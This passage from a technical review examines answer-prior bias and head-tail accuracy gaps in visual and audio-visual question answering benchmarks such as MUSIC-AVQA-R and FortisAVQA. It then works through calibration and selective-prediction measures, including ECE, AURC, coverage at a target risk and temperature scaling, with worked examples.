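Jiang and colleagues try to supply combinations missing from the training data, because weakening a prior doesn't teach a model to recognise what is rare. From pictures of green broccoli and brown food, for example, a model might learn to handle brown broccoli. Their method, X-GGM, represents the objects in a picture as a network of connected points, adds random noise to the connections or to the objects' representations, and trains the model to answer from the altered version. They report the best results at the time on both VQA-CP v2 and GQA-OOD, with LXMERT as the base model, and say that accuracy on familiar data is preserved. If so, improving accuracy on shifted data doesn't have to reduce accuracy on familiar data.

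*Overcoming Dual Drift for Continual Long-Tailed Visual Question Answering* (ICCV 2025) studies models that learn one kind of question after another. Their training data has skewed answers, and they are also prone to catastrophic forgetting, which means losing earlier skills while learning new ones. The researchers divided VQA v2 into nine tasks, such as counting, color and location, each with a long tail of rare answers.

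A classifier usually stores one vector per answer and chooses the answer whose vector best matches its representation of the picture and question. With skewed training data, common answers can dominate the space of representations. The method starts from K answer vectors of equal length, with the same angle between every pair. The cosine of that angle is −1/(K − 1), so three vectors would be 120 degrees apart. Training can rotate the vectors together but cannot give a common answer more of this space than a rare one. A second component keeps representations from earlier tasks close to their answer vectors.

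With 5,000 stored examples from earlier tasks, the method averages 40.69% over the nine tasks, compared with 37.98% for VQACL, the best previous method. Training on all tasks at once gives 46.30%. On VQA-CP v2, the method scores 25.46% and VQACL 24.05%. Two general methods for rare classes, LDAM and GCL, raise a simpler baseline from 34.30% to 35.33% and 36.64%, respectively. These scores are averages over tasks that combine common and rare answers, so they don't show whether accuracy rose on rare answers or how much it fell on common ones. Less forgetting of earlier tasks could account for much of the improvement.

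Bias can also come from the image. *Variational and Decomposed method for Mitigating Bimodal Bias* (2026) finds in an analysis of VQA-CP that language is the main source of bias for most questions, but that visual bias also needs attention in counting questions. A method that subtracts only a question prior would therefore leave some of the bias in counting questions, which have some of the largest head-tail gaps in audio-visual tests.

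*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) examines whether ordinary training creates the bias in large vision-language models. It tracks LLaVA v1.5 7B, an open model, while the model learns to follow instructions about pictures. The improvement with text alone follows almost the same curve as the improvement with text and picture together, which the paper takes as strong evidence of language bias. In a later stage, the model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and its improvement on the preferred responses is even larger with text alone than with text and picture together. Some of this is expected, since most words in a written response can be predicted from the words before them. The curves do not show how often the model gets the decisive word wrong because it ignored the picture.

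### Confidence after debiasing

Clark et al., Shrestha et al., Kervadec et al. and Ma et al. evaluate these methods by accuracy and do not report calibration. The study of continual training does not report it either. Tran et al. measure calibration on audio-visual questions for QA-TIGER, STG and TSPM, but not for MAVEN or a model trained with MCCD.

There are reasons to expect this training to affect confidence. In the example with 90% "yes" answers, BP trains the main model to assign "yes" a probability of 50% when the picture is uninformative. That confidence would be correct on a test where both answers are equally frequent, but much too low on ordinary data, where "yes" would be right nine times in ten. The penalty that pushes all answer scores toward zero also lowers confidence, whether or not the answer is correct.

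MCCD could have the reverse effect, making the model more confident without changing its answers. If two answers have scores of 2 and 1, softmax gives the first a probability of 73%. Doubling both scores raises this to 88%. Doubling can also move the fused output further from the single-source outputs, which lowers the MCCD penalty. The version in MAVEN creates the same incentive, because a more confident distribution usually diverges more from an uncertain one. The ordinary training loss limits this by penalizing confident errors on the training questions, but not on reworded questions or rare answers in the test.

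## Large generative models on head and tail questions

The models in the previous sections learned to answer mainly from MUSIC-AVQA, so its skewed answers were the main source of their priors. Large generative models learn from huge collections of text and pictures, and sometimes sound, before they get any questions from the dataset. This may help with rare answers, because a model that can already recognize a guzheng needs few training questions about one. It also makes the head-tail gap harder to interpret, because an answer that is rare in MUSIC-AVQA may have been common in the earlier data.

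### Five models on a sample of FortisAVQA

Ma and colleagues tested five large models on a 1% sample of FortisAVQA that contained 1,425 head and 698 tail questions. Two of the models, MAVEN and VideoLLaMA 2 (an open model for video and sound), had been trained on MUSIC-AVQA. The other three were tested zero-shot, meaning without that training: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-VL, and VITA, on which MAVEN is based.

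The paper gives head and tail scores for each question type. The table shows their averages, weighted by the number of questions, with head accuracy first.

| Model | Trained on MUSIC-AVQA | All nine types | Without existential and comparative types | Published overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAVEN with MCCD | yes | 75.9% / 72.2% | 77.3% / 74.2% | 74.66% |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | yes | 70.5% / 59.3% | 70.0% / 65.6% | 66.85% |
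| Qwen2.5-VL | no | 55.5% / 64.0% | 58.0% / 64.3% | 57.07% |
| GPT-4o | no | 52.6% / 63.0% | 56.7% / 62.8% | 56.06% |
| VITA | no | 54.2% / 40.0% | 50.0% / 42.2% | 48.66% |

Both trained models do better on common answers. Much of VideoLLaMA 2's 11-point gap comes from existential questions, where it scores 88.0% on the head and 44.4% on the tail. Without the three nearly balanced question types, VideoLLaMA 2's gap is about four points and MAVEN's is about three. Only 407 tail questions remain in that comparison, so either gap could be due to chance.

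GPT-4o scores 10 points higher on rare answers than on common ones, and Qwen2.5-VL scores 8 points higher. Neither model learned the skew in MUSIC-AVQA's training questions, so they should not particularly favor its common answers. Some tail questions also seem to be easier. On temporal questions, all five models score higher on the tail than on the head, including MAVEN (88.3% versus 48.3%), whose training should have favored the head.

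Ma and colleagues conclude that large models are consistently more robust than small ones. They base this partly on the three zero-shot models scoring higher on FortisAVQA than on a sample of the original test. GPT-4o's reported rise from 54.06% to 56.06% comes mostly from a change in averaging. The lower figure is a plain average of the nine question types, and weighting each type by its number of questions gives about 55.7%. With the same weighting, Qwen2.5-VL still rises from about 50.5% to 58.3%.

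The zero-shot models may have answered without using the audio. Ma and colleagues describe GPT-4o as a model for images and text, and You and colleagues list no audio component for Qwen2.5-VL. VITA could not take a written question, a video and a soundtrack together until it was trained further as MAVEN. Qwen2.5-VL still answers 88.1% of the head questions on audio counting correctly, almost as many as MAVEN (90.0%). A question such as "Is there a cello sound?" is often easy to answer from a picture of someone playing the cello. On tail questions of the same type, Qwen2.5-VL scores 57.1% and MAVEN 72.1%, but there are only 43 of these questions, so the difference is about six answers.

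### Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B

Dehdashti reports the highest published scores on head and tail questions, for Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B. This system adds audio input to Qwen2-VL, an open model for text and images, using the audio encoder of Whisper, a speech-recognition network. The encoder is frozen, meaning that training doesn't change it.

Whisper processes the soundtrack in windows of up to 30 seconds. The system averages its output for each window into 32 vectors, each covering about 0.94 seconds of music. A single linear layer then converts the vectors into a form that the language model can process alongside eight frames from the video. The system also converts the question to synthetic speech and passes it through Whisper. It has no special component for matching sounds to places in the picture, so the language model's ordinary attention mechanism has to connect them.

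Training used 8,000 questions, about a quarter of the official training set. Dehdashti first trained only the linear layer for music, then also slightly adjusted the language model. On the 7,402 test questions whose videos were still available, three runs with different random seeds scored 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1%.

On MUSIC-AVQA-R, the model from the run that scored 97.3% answered 96.5% of 3,000 head questions and 95.6% of 3,000 tail questions correctly. Excluding existential and comparative questions, its accuracy is about 95.7% on the head and 94.0% on the tail, calculated from the scores by type, so the gap is still small. It also does well on tail questions where earlier models did poorly, scoring 97.9% on visual counting and 97.4% on audio-visual counting, compared with 54.6% and 33.6% for QA-TIGER.

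Dehdashti describes the tail as rare phrasings and presents the result as evidence of robustness to rewording. In the benchmark, however, the tail consists of questions with rare answers, and both head and tail are reworded. Dehdashti's samples seem to follow the benchmark's definition, since visual counting makes up 18.1% of the head sample and 4.7% of the tail sample, close to the 18% and 4% expected from the answer-based split. The scores therefore concern rare answers, and the result is more relevant to answer priors than Dehdashti suggests.

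### How far to trust the 96%

The result comes from a single-author preprint, and no independent group has reported replicating it, although the code and trained models are public. The questions whose videos were still available may be easier or harder than the full set. Dehdashti chose the model's design using the same 7,402 questions and acknowledges that the scores may therefore be too high. The rephrased questions are not an independent test, because they have the same videos and answers, and many of the videos probably also appear in the training data.

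The training runs differ by up to 7.5 points, far more than the 0.9-point gap between head and tail. Most of the variation is in comparative questions, where accuracy ranged from about 76% in one run to 100% in another. Only one run was tested on MUSIC-AVQA-R, so the head-tail gap in the other two is unknown.

An experiment meant to measure how much the model depends on sound raises a more serious doubt. Dehdashti removed both the music and the question, leaving only the eight frames and a fixed instruction to answer. The model still scored 53.7% overall and about 80% on both types of comparative question. Comparative questions have yes-or-no answers, which are nearly balanced in MUSIC-AVQA-R. If the answers are similarly balanced in the original dataset, always giving the more common one would score little more than 50% on them.

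Dehdashti suggests that the model falls back on frequent answers or on associations between pictures and answers. Frequency alone can't explain 80%, so the frames must indicate the answer even when the model doesn't know which comparison is being made. The model may have memorized clips that it saw in training. The experiment does not test this, but one with entirely new videos would.

Label errors are another reason for caution. Liu and colleagues corrected about 13% of the training labels they checked for "Is there a voiceover?" Yet Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B agrees with the original labels on 99.2% of existential questions, the type that includes this template. A model that used only pictures and sound would probably disagree more often, unless the test labels are much more consistent than the training labels.

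The system's audio comparisons are also puzzling. The trained model scores 77.2% when the music is removed but the question is kept, while a version trained with coarser music features, at about 1.9 seconds per vector, scores only 70.5% with the music present. Dehdashti concludes that accuracy depends on preserving detail over time, which seems plausible for questions about who plays first. But a model with less useful music features could have learned to rely on the pictures instead, so some of the 27-point difference between the coarser version and the best one may reflect unsuccessful training.

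### The same model before and after training

Dehdashti also tested Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, an open model that accepts text, pictures, video and sound. It scored 56.8% zero-shot, close to the 53.7% that Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B scored without the question. After training on the same 8,000 questions, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 80.9%.

The untrained model may still be using the question, despite the similarity between 56.8% and 53.7%. It scores 83.1% on audio questions and about 52% on both visual and audio-visual ones, which would be unlikely if it were guessing blindly. Unlike the untrained model, the system without the question had already learned which answers the dataset uses and had seen some of the videos.

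| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Audio | Visual | Audio-visual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 83.1% | 52.1% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| After training | 85.1% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 80.9% |

Training raised accuracy by 33 points on visual questions but by only 2 on audio questions. Much of the gain on visual questions probably came from learning what the dataset's questions mean and which words count as answers, because 8,000 questions are unlikely to have taught a large model to recognize instruments in pictures so much better.

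Ra, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Evidence Decoding for Audio-Visual Hallucination Mitigation*, report a zero-shot score of 64.5% for the same model on MUSIC-AVQA, nearly eight points higher than Dehdashti's. The two studies used different test questions and procedures. For instance, Dehdashti gave the model spoken questions and only the first 30 seconds of music. Zero-shot scores therefore depend on the procedure as well as the model, so a difference of a few points between two papers is weak evidence that one model is better.

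### How scoring can penalize an untrained model

Under Dehdashti's exact-match rule, "indoors" is wrong if the reference is "indoor", and "2" is wrong if it is "two". Answers are also limited to five tokens, so one that begins with "There are" may be cut off before the number, and it would not match even if it were complete. Training on the dataset teaches a model to reply with one of the 42 accepted answers, which removes this penalty whether or not the model's audio or visual perception has improved.

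GPT-4o's results suggest a similar problem, although Ma and colleagues describe their measure only as standard accuracy. On audio-visual comparative questions, GPT-4o scores 13.7% on the head and 63.2% on the tail. The two scores add up to 77%, whereas random yes-or-no answers would give about 100%. Either GPT-4o gives the wrong answer more often than chance, even after allowing for its bias towards one word, or some of its replies are neither "yes" nor "no". If it received no soundtrack, "I can't tell which is louder" would be a sensible reply but would still count as an error.

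Strict scoring can also distort the gap between head and tail. The most common answer to one temporal template is "simultaneously", but a model not trained on the dataset might write "at the same time" or "both" and be marked wrong. If the tail contains more answers with only one usual name, such as "violin", the model will lose more points on the head. This could explain part of GPT-4o's result on temporal questions, 30.5% on the head and 71.7% on the tail. Checking its replies would show whether it does.

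One alternative is to accept the label closest in meaning to the reply. *AVROBUSTBENCH* (2025), a test of how well models recognize sounds and actions in corrupted videos, does this by converting the reply and every label into vectors with CLIP and choosing the most similar label. This would probably accept "indoors" for "indoor", but it would also assign a label to a refusal, and small differences in wording could determine whether a reply is labeled "left" or "right". Another option is to give the model the list of 42 answers and ask it to choose one, which makes the task more like a trained classifier's.

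### What "tail" means for a pretrained model

For a model trained only on MUSIC-AVQA, a tail answer is one that it has seldom seen with that type of question. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Omni were trained on different data, so a tail answer in MUSIC-AVQA may not be rare for them. For example, "no" is a tail answer to existential questions in MUSIC-AVQA, but it is not rare in ordinary text. A general model may be biased towards answering "yes", or towards "guitar" over "pipa", but these biases need not match the answer frequencies in the dataset.

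A small head-tail gap is weak evidence that a large generative model makes little use of priors. Its priors may differ from those the test was built to detect. It may also have seen the test material, because the dataset has been public since 2022 and most of the videos come from YouTube. Memorized answers would raise accuracy on both head and tail questions and could hide a gap that would appear with new material.

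Training on MUSIC-AVQA brings the label closer to its original meaning, but the model then has priors from both its earlier training and the dataset. If it already tended to answer "yes" and learns that "yes" is common in the dataset, both will raise its head accuracy.

One could define a separate tail for each model by asking it every question without the video and recording the probability it assigns to the correct answer. Questions with a low probability would form that model's tail, regardless of how common their answers are in MUSIC-AVQA. Different models would then have different tails, so their tail scores would no longer be directly comparable.

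The method that Ra and colleagues propose, Relevant Evidence Decoding (RED), already calculates such question-only probabilities and uses them to adjust a model's answers without further training. The model first decides from the question whether it needs the sound, the pictures or both. For a question about sound, the score of a possible next word w is then, apart from a step that centers the scores,

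score(w) = log p(w | sound, pictures, question) + log p(w | sound, question) − log p(w | question).

The last two terms together measure how much the sound adds to what the question alone suggests. If a word is likely only because it is a common reply to that kind of question, the two terms cancel and the word gets no boost.

RED raises the accuracy of the untrained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 2.6 points to 67.1% on the full MUSIC-AVQA test, and from 31.9% to 40.5% on a subset called MUSIC-AVQA-Hard. In a control similar to Shrestha and colleagues' test of random image regions on photograph questions, Ra and colleagues chose the kind of evidence at random. Accuracy on the hard subset still rose to 37.7%, so about two thirds of the gain did not depend on choosing the relevant evidence. On the full test, however, random choices lowered accuracy to 62.6%. Ra and colleagues do not report results separately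 for rare and common answers, so it is unclear whether RED narrows the head-tail gap.

### Does music require specialized models?

You et al. argue that general multimodal models are not enough for questions about music, which involve many overlapping instruments and precise timing. They recommend models with dedicated components for locating sounds in space and time. In their survey, GPT-4o scores 54.06% and Qwen2.5-VL 50.14% on the original test, while Amuse, a specialized model that aligns sound and video by the beat, scores 83.52%.

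These numbers support a narrower claim, that general models not trained on MUSIC-AVQA do badly under this scoring. Amuse was trained on it and the other two were not, and at least Qwen2.5-VL received no audio. The survey also includes a counterexample in CAT, which combines a general language model with pretrained encoders. It scores 84.3% even though You and colleagues classify it as having no dedicated space-and-time design. They suggest that it may rely on correlations learned in pretraining, which is possible, but the accuracy scores do not test this.

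The evidence from rephrased questions is more limited. Of the models in the survey's table for MUSIC-AVQA-R, only LAViT, LAVisH and the MCCD model are classified as having the recommended design. These three average 51.9% on audio-visual questions, against 47.7% for the seven classified as lacking it. Without the MCCD model, which was trained specifically to resist bias, the other two average 47.1%, slightly below the models without the recommended design.

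Qwen2.5-Omni is a better comparison because its design stays the same. Training on 8,000 questions raises its accuracy by 24 points, which puts it above QA-TIGER (77.62%) and below Amuse, though it was tested on fewer questions. A general model can thus do well without a specialized design if it is trained for the task. Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B also has no dedicated matching component and would be a much stronger counterexample, but only if its scores hold up on new videos.

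Specialized components might still help a large model with questions about who plays first or where a sound comes from. Neither Dehdashti nor You and colleagues compare the same large model with and without them.

### Newer models and other shifted data

More recent studies find that general models still have trouble using the right evidence. Ra and colleagues took questions from AVHBench, a test of conflicts between sound and picture, and replaced the sound or picture each question asked about so that the correct answer changed. On average, three open models answered both versions correctly in 59.7% of cases when given only the relevant sound or picture, but in only 44.0% when given sound and picture together. As with Liu and colleagues' paired questions, a model gets no credit for repeating its usual answer to both versions.

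*AVROBUSTBENCH* reports large drops in performance for VideoLLaMA 2 and PandaGPT when both sound and picture are degraded. The benchmark varies input quality and tests classification, so it does not show how the models would handle questions with rare answers.

A search found no head and tail scores on MUSIC-AVQA-R or FortisAVQA for any current frontier model. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is the most recent commercial model with published scores on either. Later entries such as *AV-Master* are specialized models trained on the dataset. The strongest current models' performance on these tail questions is therefore unknown, and GPT-4o's 63.0%, apparently achieved without sound, is a poor basis for estimating it.

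## How confidence is measured, and what theory predicts for rare answers

A model that often gets rare answers wrong does less harm if its confidence on those questions is low, because it can then decline to answer them. Researchers check whether confidence matches the share of correct answers (calibration) and whether correct answers get higher confidence than wrong ones (ranking). A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

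### Calibration on average and for each input

Let conf(x) be the confidence a model attaches to its answer for input x. The model is calibrated on average if, for every confidence level p,

P(answer is correct | conf(x) = p) = p.

If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the image and text classifiers of the time were usually miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence. They suggest this happens because a large network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can reduce its training loss further only by becoming more confident, and this confidence carries over to new examples that it gets wrong.

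Tran and colleagues contrast this with a stricter condition, calibration for each input:

conf(x) = P(answer is correct | x).

A model can meet the weaker condition even if its confidence does not help anyone decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right on 70% of questions and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7 is calibrated on average. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, make the same point about a predictor that always outputs the base rate. The stricter condition is hard to test because each question about a clip yields only one right or wrong answer, which is too little to estimate a frequency. In practice, researchers can only check calibration within groups of questions, so the result depends on how they choose the groups.

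### Ten answers ranked by confidence

The invented list below shows how the standard measures work. It contains ten answers, seven of them correct, ordered from most to least confident. At each row, coverage is the share of questions the model answers if it stops there, and risk is the error rate on those questions.

| Confidence | Correct? | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | yes | 10% | 0% |
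| 0.95 | yes | 20% | 0% |
| 0.92 | no | 30% | 33.3% |
| 0.90 | yes | 40% | 25.0% |
| 0.85 | yes | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.78 | yes | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.70 | no | 70% | 28.6% |
| 0.62 | yes | 80% | 25.0% |
| 0.55 | yes | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.45 | no | 100% | 30.0% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) divides the answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

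ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. With bins 0.2 wide, the top five answers have an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.80, a gap of 0.12. The next three have an average confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 0.67, and the last two have 0.50 for both. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.033 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07, or 7%.

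ECE depends on the width of the bins. With bins 0.1 wide, the same ten answers have an ECE of 25.4%, because most bins contain only one or two answers, so a bin's accuracy can hardly match its confidence. Larger test sets reduce this effect, but a small group of rare-answer questions can have a higher ECE than a large group just because it is smaller.

Coverage at a target risk, C@r, is the largest coverage at which risk is at most r. In the list, C@20% is 60% and C@5% is 20%. Risk jumps to 33.3% at the third answer, then falls as the model answers more questions, so it does not rise steadily with coverage. A single error among the most confident answers can therefore reduce C@r to almost zero when the target risk is low.

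The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) summarises all thresholds. For a ranked list of n answers, one can calculate it as the average of the n risks:

AURC = (1/n) × Σ risk_k, for k = 1 to n.

For the ten answers this is 20.1%. If the seven correct answers came first, it would be 6.5%.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) emphasises that C@r and AURC depend only on how confidence ranks the answers. ECE depends on the confidence values themselves. Halving every confidence in the list leaves C@r and AURC unchanged but raises the ECE from 7% to 31.5%. Replacing every confidence with 0.70 lowers the ECE to zero but removes the ranking, so the model must answer every question or none, and C@20% falls from 60% to zero.

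The same distinction undermines one step in Tran and colleagues' theory. They prove that ranking by a score calibrated for each input gives the lowest possible risk at every coverage. They also argue that a score with a smaller mean squared error must rank answers closer to the ideal order, which does not follow. Suppose one score gives the seven correct answers 0.2 and the three wrong ones 0.1. Its ranking is perfect, but its mean squared error is 0.451. A constant score of 0.7 has an error of only 0.21 and doesn't rank the answers at all. Lower error often goes with better ranking, but the ranking still has to be measured directly.

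### The ceiling for a perfect selector

Even a perfect selector, which always knows whether the model's answer is correct, cannot reach full coverage at low risk if the model makes mistakes. Suppose the model's accuracy is a. The perfect selector accepts all correct answers first, which gives a coverage of a with no errors. It can then add wrong answers until it reaches the permitted risk r. At a coverage C above a, the share of wrong answers among those it gives is (C − a)/C. Setting this equal to r gives

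largest possible coverage = a / (1 − r),

with a maximum of 100%. This follows from the upper bound that Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, use for accuracy at a given coverage. A model with 70% accuracy can answer at most 70.7% of the questions at 1% risk, 77.8% at 10% and 87.5% at 20%. With only ten answers, the last limit rounds down to eight.

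Published results fit the formula. In a test of text question answering, Kamath and colleagues report a best possible coverage of 74.92% at 20% risk and 66.59% at 10% risk, both of which imply an accuracy of 59.9%. On MUSIC-AVQA, QA-TIGER reaches 14% coverage at 1% risk, compared with a ceiling of about 78%.

The formula assumes that every answer is either right or wrong. *Reliable Visual Question Answering* (Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset with ten human answers per question, which gives partial credit to an answer that few annotators chose. The paper's most accurate model scores 70.01%, so the formula predicts a best possible coverage of 70.7% at 1% risk, but the actual figure is 65.71%. The formula is too high because part of the model's score comes from partly correct answers, which add to the risk when the selector accepts them. At 10% and 20% risk, the limit is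 loose enough to accept these answers, and the formula holds again.

Rabanser and Papernot give five reasons for the gap below the ceiling: inherently ambiguous inputs, a model too limited for the task, poor ranking, small test sets, and practical problems such as imperfect training and distribution shift. A better selector directly improves only the ranking. For example, when a missing soundtrack forces a model to guess, no score based on the input can separate its correct guesses from its wrong ones.

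### Charging for wrong answers

C@r requires a fixed limit on the error rate. It may be easier to decide how bad one wrong answer is compared with one correct answer. Whitehead and colleagues therefore propose effective reliability, which gives

- the usual accuracy credit for an answer that is at least partly correct,
- −c for a wrong answer,
- 0 for abstaining,

and averages these values over all questions. A model that abstains only when it would be entirely wrong scores exactly its ordinary accuracy, whatever the penalty c.

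With a penalty of 1, the best strategy for the ten-answer list is to give the first nine answers. Seven are correct and two are wrong, so the score is (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5, compared with 0.4 for giving all ten. With a penalty of 10, the best strategy is to give only the first two answers, which scores 0.2, compared with −2.3 for giving all ten.

The penalty also determines how confident a model should be before it answers. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is p − c(1 − p), which is positive only if

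p > c / (1 + c).

The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1, about 91% for 10 and about 99% for 100. A calibrated model could use these thresholds directly, but a badly calibrated one needs a threshold tuned on labelled examples. Whitehead and colleagues tune theirs on validation questions. In their main results, Tran and colleagues choose the threshold for C@r using the test answers, which is less realistic, but they report that thresholds chosen on validation questions give test risks close to the target.

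### The usual confidence scores

The simplest confidence score is maximum softmax probability (MSP), the probability that the classifier gives its top answer. It needs no extra training or computation. Whitehead and colleagues mention that synonyms can split the probability, which lowers MSP. If a model gives "sofa" 45% and "couch" 45%, its MSP is 45%, although the two answers name the same object and total 90%.

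Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network several times, each time switching off a different random selection of its units. The score is the highest probability after averaging over all runs:

conf(x) = max_k (1/M) × Σ p_k^(m), for runs m = 1 to M.

If "yes" gets 90% in one run and 10% in the next, its average is only 50%, a sign of instability that would not show up in a single run. Running the network M times takes about M times as long as running it once. Kamath and colleagues used 30 runs on text questions and found that the average ranked answers better than MSP. Using the variation between runs as the score did much worse than either.

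Vector scaling adjusts the scores s_k that go into softmax, which are called logits. Each answer k has its own multiplier w_k and offset b_k:

adjusted logit = w_k × s_k + b_k.

Fitting the multipliers and offsets on validation data can change the ranking of inputs and, occasionally, the answer. With 42 answers there are 84 numbers to fit, and those for rare answers depend on few examples. Each offset makes its answer more or less likely for every input, so fitting the offsets on skewed validation data preserves or restores the skewed prior.

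Doctor, the fourth score that Tran and colleagues test, uses all the probabilities:

conf(x) = Σ p_k².

Doctor measures confidence as the probability that two random draws from the model's distribution give the same answer. Suppose a model gives its top answer 50% for two different inputs. For the first, a single alternative has the other 50%, and for the second, the remaining 41 answers share it equally. MSP is 0.5 for both, while Doctor gives 0.50 and 0.26. Tran and colleagues argue that accounting for confusion among many answers improves the ranking. But if the probabilities are calibrated for each input, both top answers are correct half the time and there is no reason to rank the first higher. Doctor can therefore only help by compensating for errors in the probabilities. If only two answers have any probability, it ranks inputs the same way as MSP.

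Doctor is also never higher than MSP, because Σ p_k² ≤ max_k p_k × Σ p_k = max_k p_k. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, MSP is 0.9 and Doctor is 0.82. Using Doctor as the confidence in the ECE formula can therefore make an overconfident model look better calibrated just because Doctor's values are lower. Evidence of better ranking has to come from a lower AURC or a higher C@r, not from a lower ECE.

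All four scores use only the classifier's output, although the dropout score samples that output repeatedly. Whitehead and colleagues instead train a small network, called a selector, to predict whether the answer is correct, using the representations of the question, picture and answer. Tran and colleagues' own method combines such a prediction with MSP.

### Can temperature scaling change the ranking?

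Temperature scaling is a simpler way to calibrate a model than vector scaling. It divides all logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p_k = exp(s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(s_j / T).

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even and lowers confidence, without changing which answer ranks first. Guo and colleagues found that adjusting this single number calibrated image classifiers at least as well as more complicated methods.

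Whitehead and colleagues and Tran and colleagues both left temperature scaling out of their experiments because, they write, it preserves the ranking of examples and so cannot affect selective prediction. This is true when there are two possible answers, as *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) notes, but not in general.

Two inputs are enough for a counterexample with 42 possible answers, the number in MUSIC-AVQA. For input A, the top answer has a logit of 0, the second has −0.1, and the other forty have −20. For input B, the top answer has a logit of 0 and the other forty-one have −4.

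| | MSP at T = 1 | MSP at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input A: one close rival | 0.525 | 0.512 |
| Input B: forty-one weak rivals | 0.571 | 0.153 |

At T = 1, a selector would accept B before A. At T = 2 it would accept A first, by a wide margin.

The reason is clearer when MSP is written in terms of the gaps d_j between the top logit and the others, as in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025):

MSP at temperature T = 1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T)).

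With one rival, a larger gap gives higher confidence at every temperature, so the order of inputs by confidence never changes. With several, the sum depends on both the number of rivals and their distance. Raising the temperature barely changes the contribution of A's close rival (0.90 to 0.95), but it raises the combined contribution of B's weak rivals from 0.75 to 5.55. A and B swap order at a temperature of about 1.05, so even a slight adjustment can reverse such a pair. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives another example, in which three images have three different orders at temperatures of 0.3, 1 and 3. *PAC Confidence Sets for Deep Neural Networks via Calibrated Prediction* (2020) states that temperature keeps the order of answers within one input, but not across inputs.

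Rabanser and Papernot found that, in practice, temperature scaling clearly improved the ECE of image classifiers but hardly changed how far their ranking was from perfect. It still reverses the order of every pair of inputs that trades places once between temperature 1 and the fitted temperature. The two sums are equal only at the temperature where the pair trades places, so *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* understates the effect when it concludes that only the vanishingly small subset of inputs with equal sums can benefit.

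The effect could be larger in AVQA than in ordinary image classification, because the same 42-answer classifier handles both yes-or-no questions and questions with many plausible answers. Input A resembles an uncertain yes-or-no question, and B resembles a question about an instrument or a count, with the doubt spread over many alternatives. Raising the temperature would tend to move questions like B down the ranking, including those about rare instruments. Tran and colleagues' reason for omitting the method is therefore unsound, though testing it might still have shown little difference. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) points out that the rankings from MSP and Doctor both depend on the scale of the logits, so a comparison between them can also change without any change in the model's answers.

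### When the answer prior changes

A model can be calibrated on skewed data and miscalibrated on balanced data even if it has learned everything correctly. Bayes' rule shows why. The probability of answer y given input x is proportional to how likely the input is if y is correct, times the prior for y:

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) × p(y).

Suppose the prior changes from p(y) to q(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. In other words, clips whose correct answer is "no" look and sound the same in both datasets, and only their number changes. The correct probabilities on the new data are then

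p_new(y | x) ∝ p_old(y | x) × q(y) / p(y).

If a question's answer is "yes" 80% of the time in training and "no" 20% of the time, the right confidence in "yes" for an uninformative clip is 80%. On a balanced set, the new weights are 0.8 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.5 for "yes" and 0.2 × 0.5/0.2 = 0.5 for "no", so the right confidence is 50%. A model that still assigns 80% is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

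The table extends the example to informative clips. The first column shows how many times more likely such a clip is when the correct answer is "yes" than when it is "no".

| Evidence for "yes" | P("yes") with 80/20 prior | P("yes") with 50/50 prior |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times likelier | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| 4 times likelier | 94.1% | 80.0% |
| Equally likely | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Half as likely | 66.7% | 33.3% |
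| One tenth as likely | 28.6% | 9.1% |

Strong evidence almost cancels the effect of the prior, so the worst miscalibration should occur where the video or sound is unclear. In the fourth row, the model answers "yes" with 67% confidence but would be right only a third of the time. In the last row, it answers "no" with 71% confidence and would be right 91% of the time. Theory therefore predicts overconfidence in answers that used to be common and underconfidence in those that used to be rare, rather than a general rise in confidence.

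Temperature scaling cannot fix this because it cannot change the "yes" in the fourth row to a "no". The correct adjustment adds log(q(y)/p(y)) to the logit of each answer, which is a special case of vector scaling with all multipliers equal to 1. It requires either the new prior or labelled data to estimate it from. The prior must also be specific enough, since a single correction for all existential questions would be wrong for a template in which 90% of the answers are "yes".

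The assumption about inputs only partly holds for the audio-visual tests. Balancing MUSIC-AVQA v2.0 changed the mix of videos as well as the answers, and MUSIC-AVQA-R has reworded questions, which are part of the input. A change in calibration on either test may therefore have causes other than the prior.

### What head and tail ECE can mean

Questions are sorted into head and tail by their correct answer, which the model does not have when it computes its confidence. Calculating ECE separately for the two groups may therefore not show whether confidence is less reliable on rare answers.

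A model that always answers "yes" with a confidence of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated overall if "yes" is correct for 80% of the questions. On the head, where the correct answer is always "yes", its accuracy is 100%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. On the tail, where the correct answer is never "yes", its accuracy is zero and the gap is 0.8. The model therefore seems underconfident on common answers and extremely overconfident on rare ones, although 0.8 is the right confidence for someone who does not yet know the answer.

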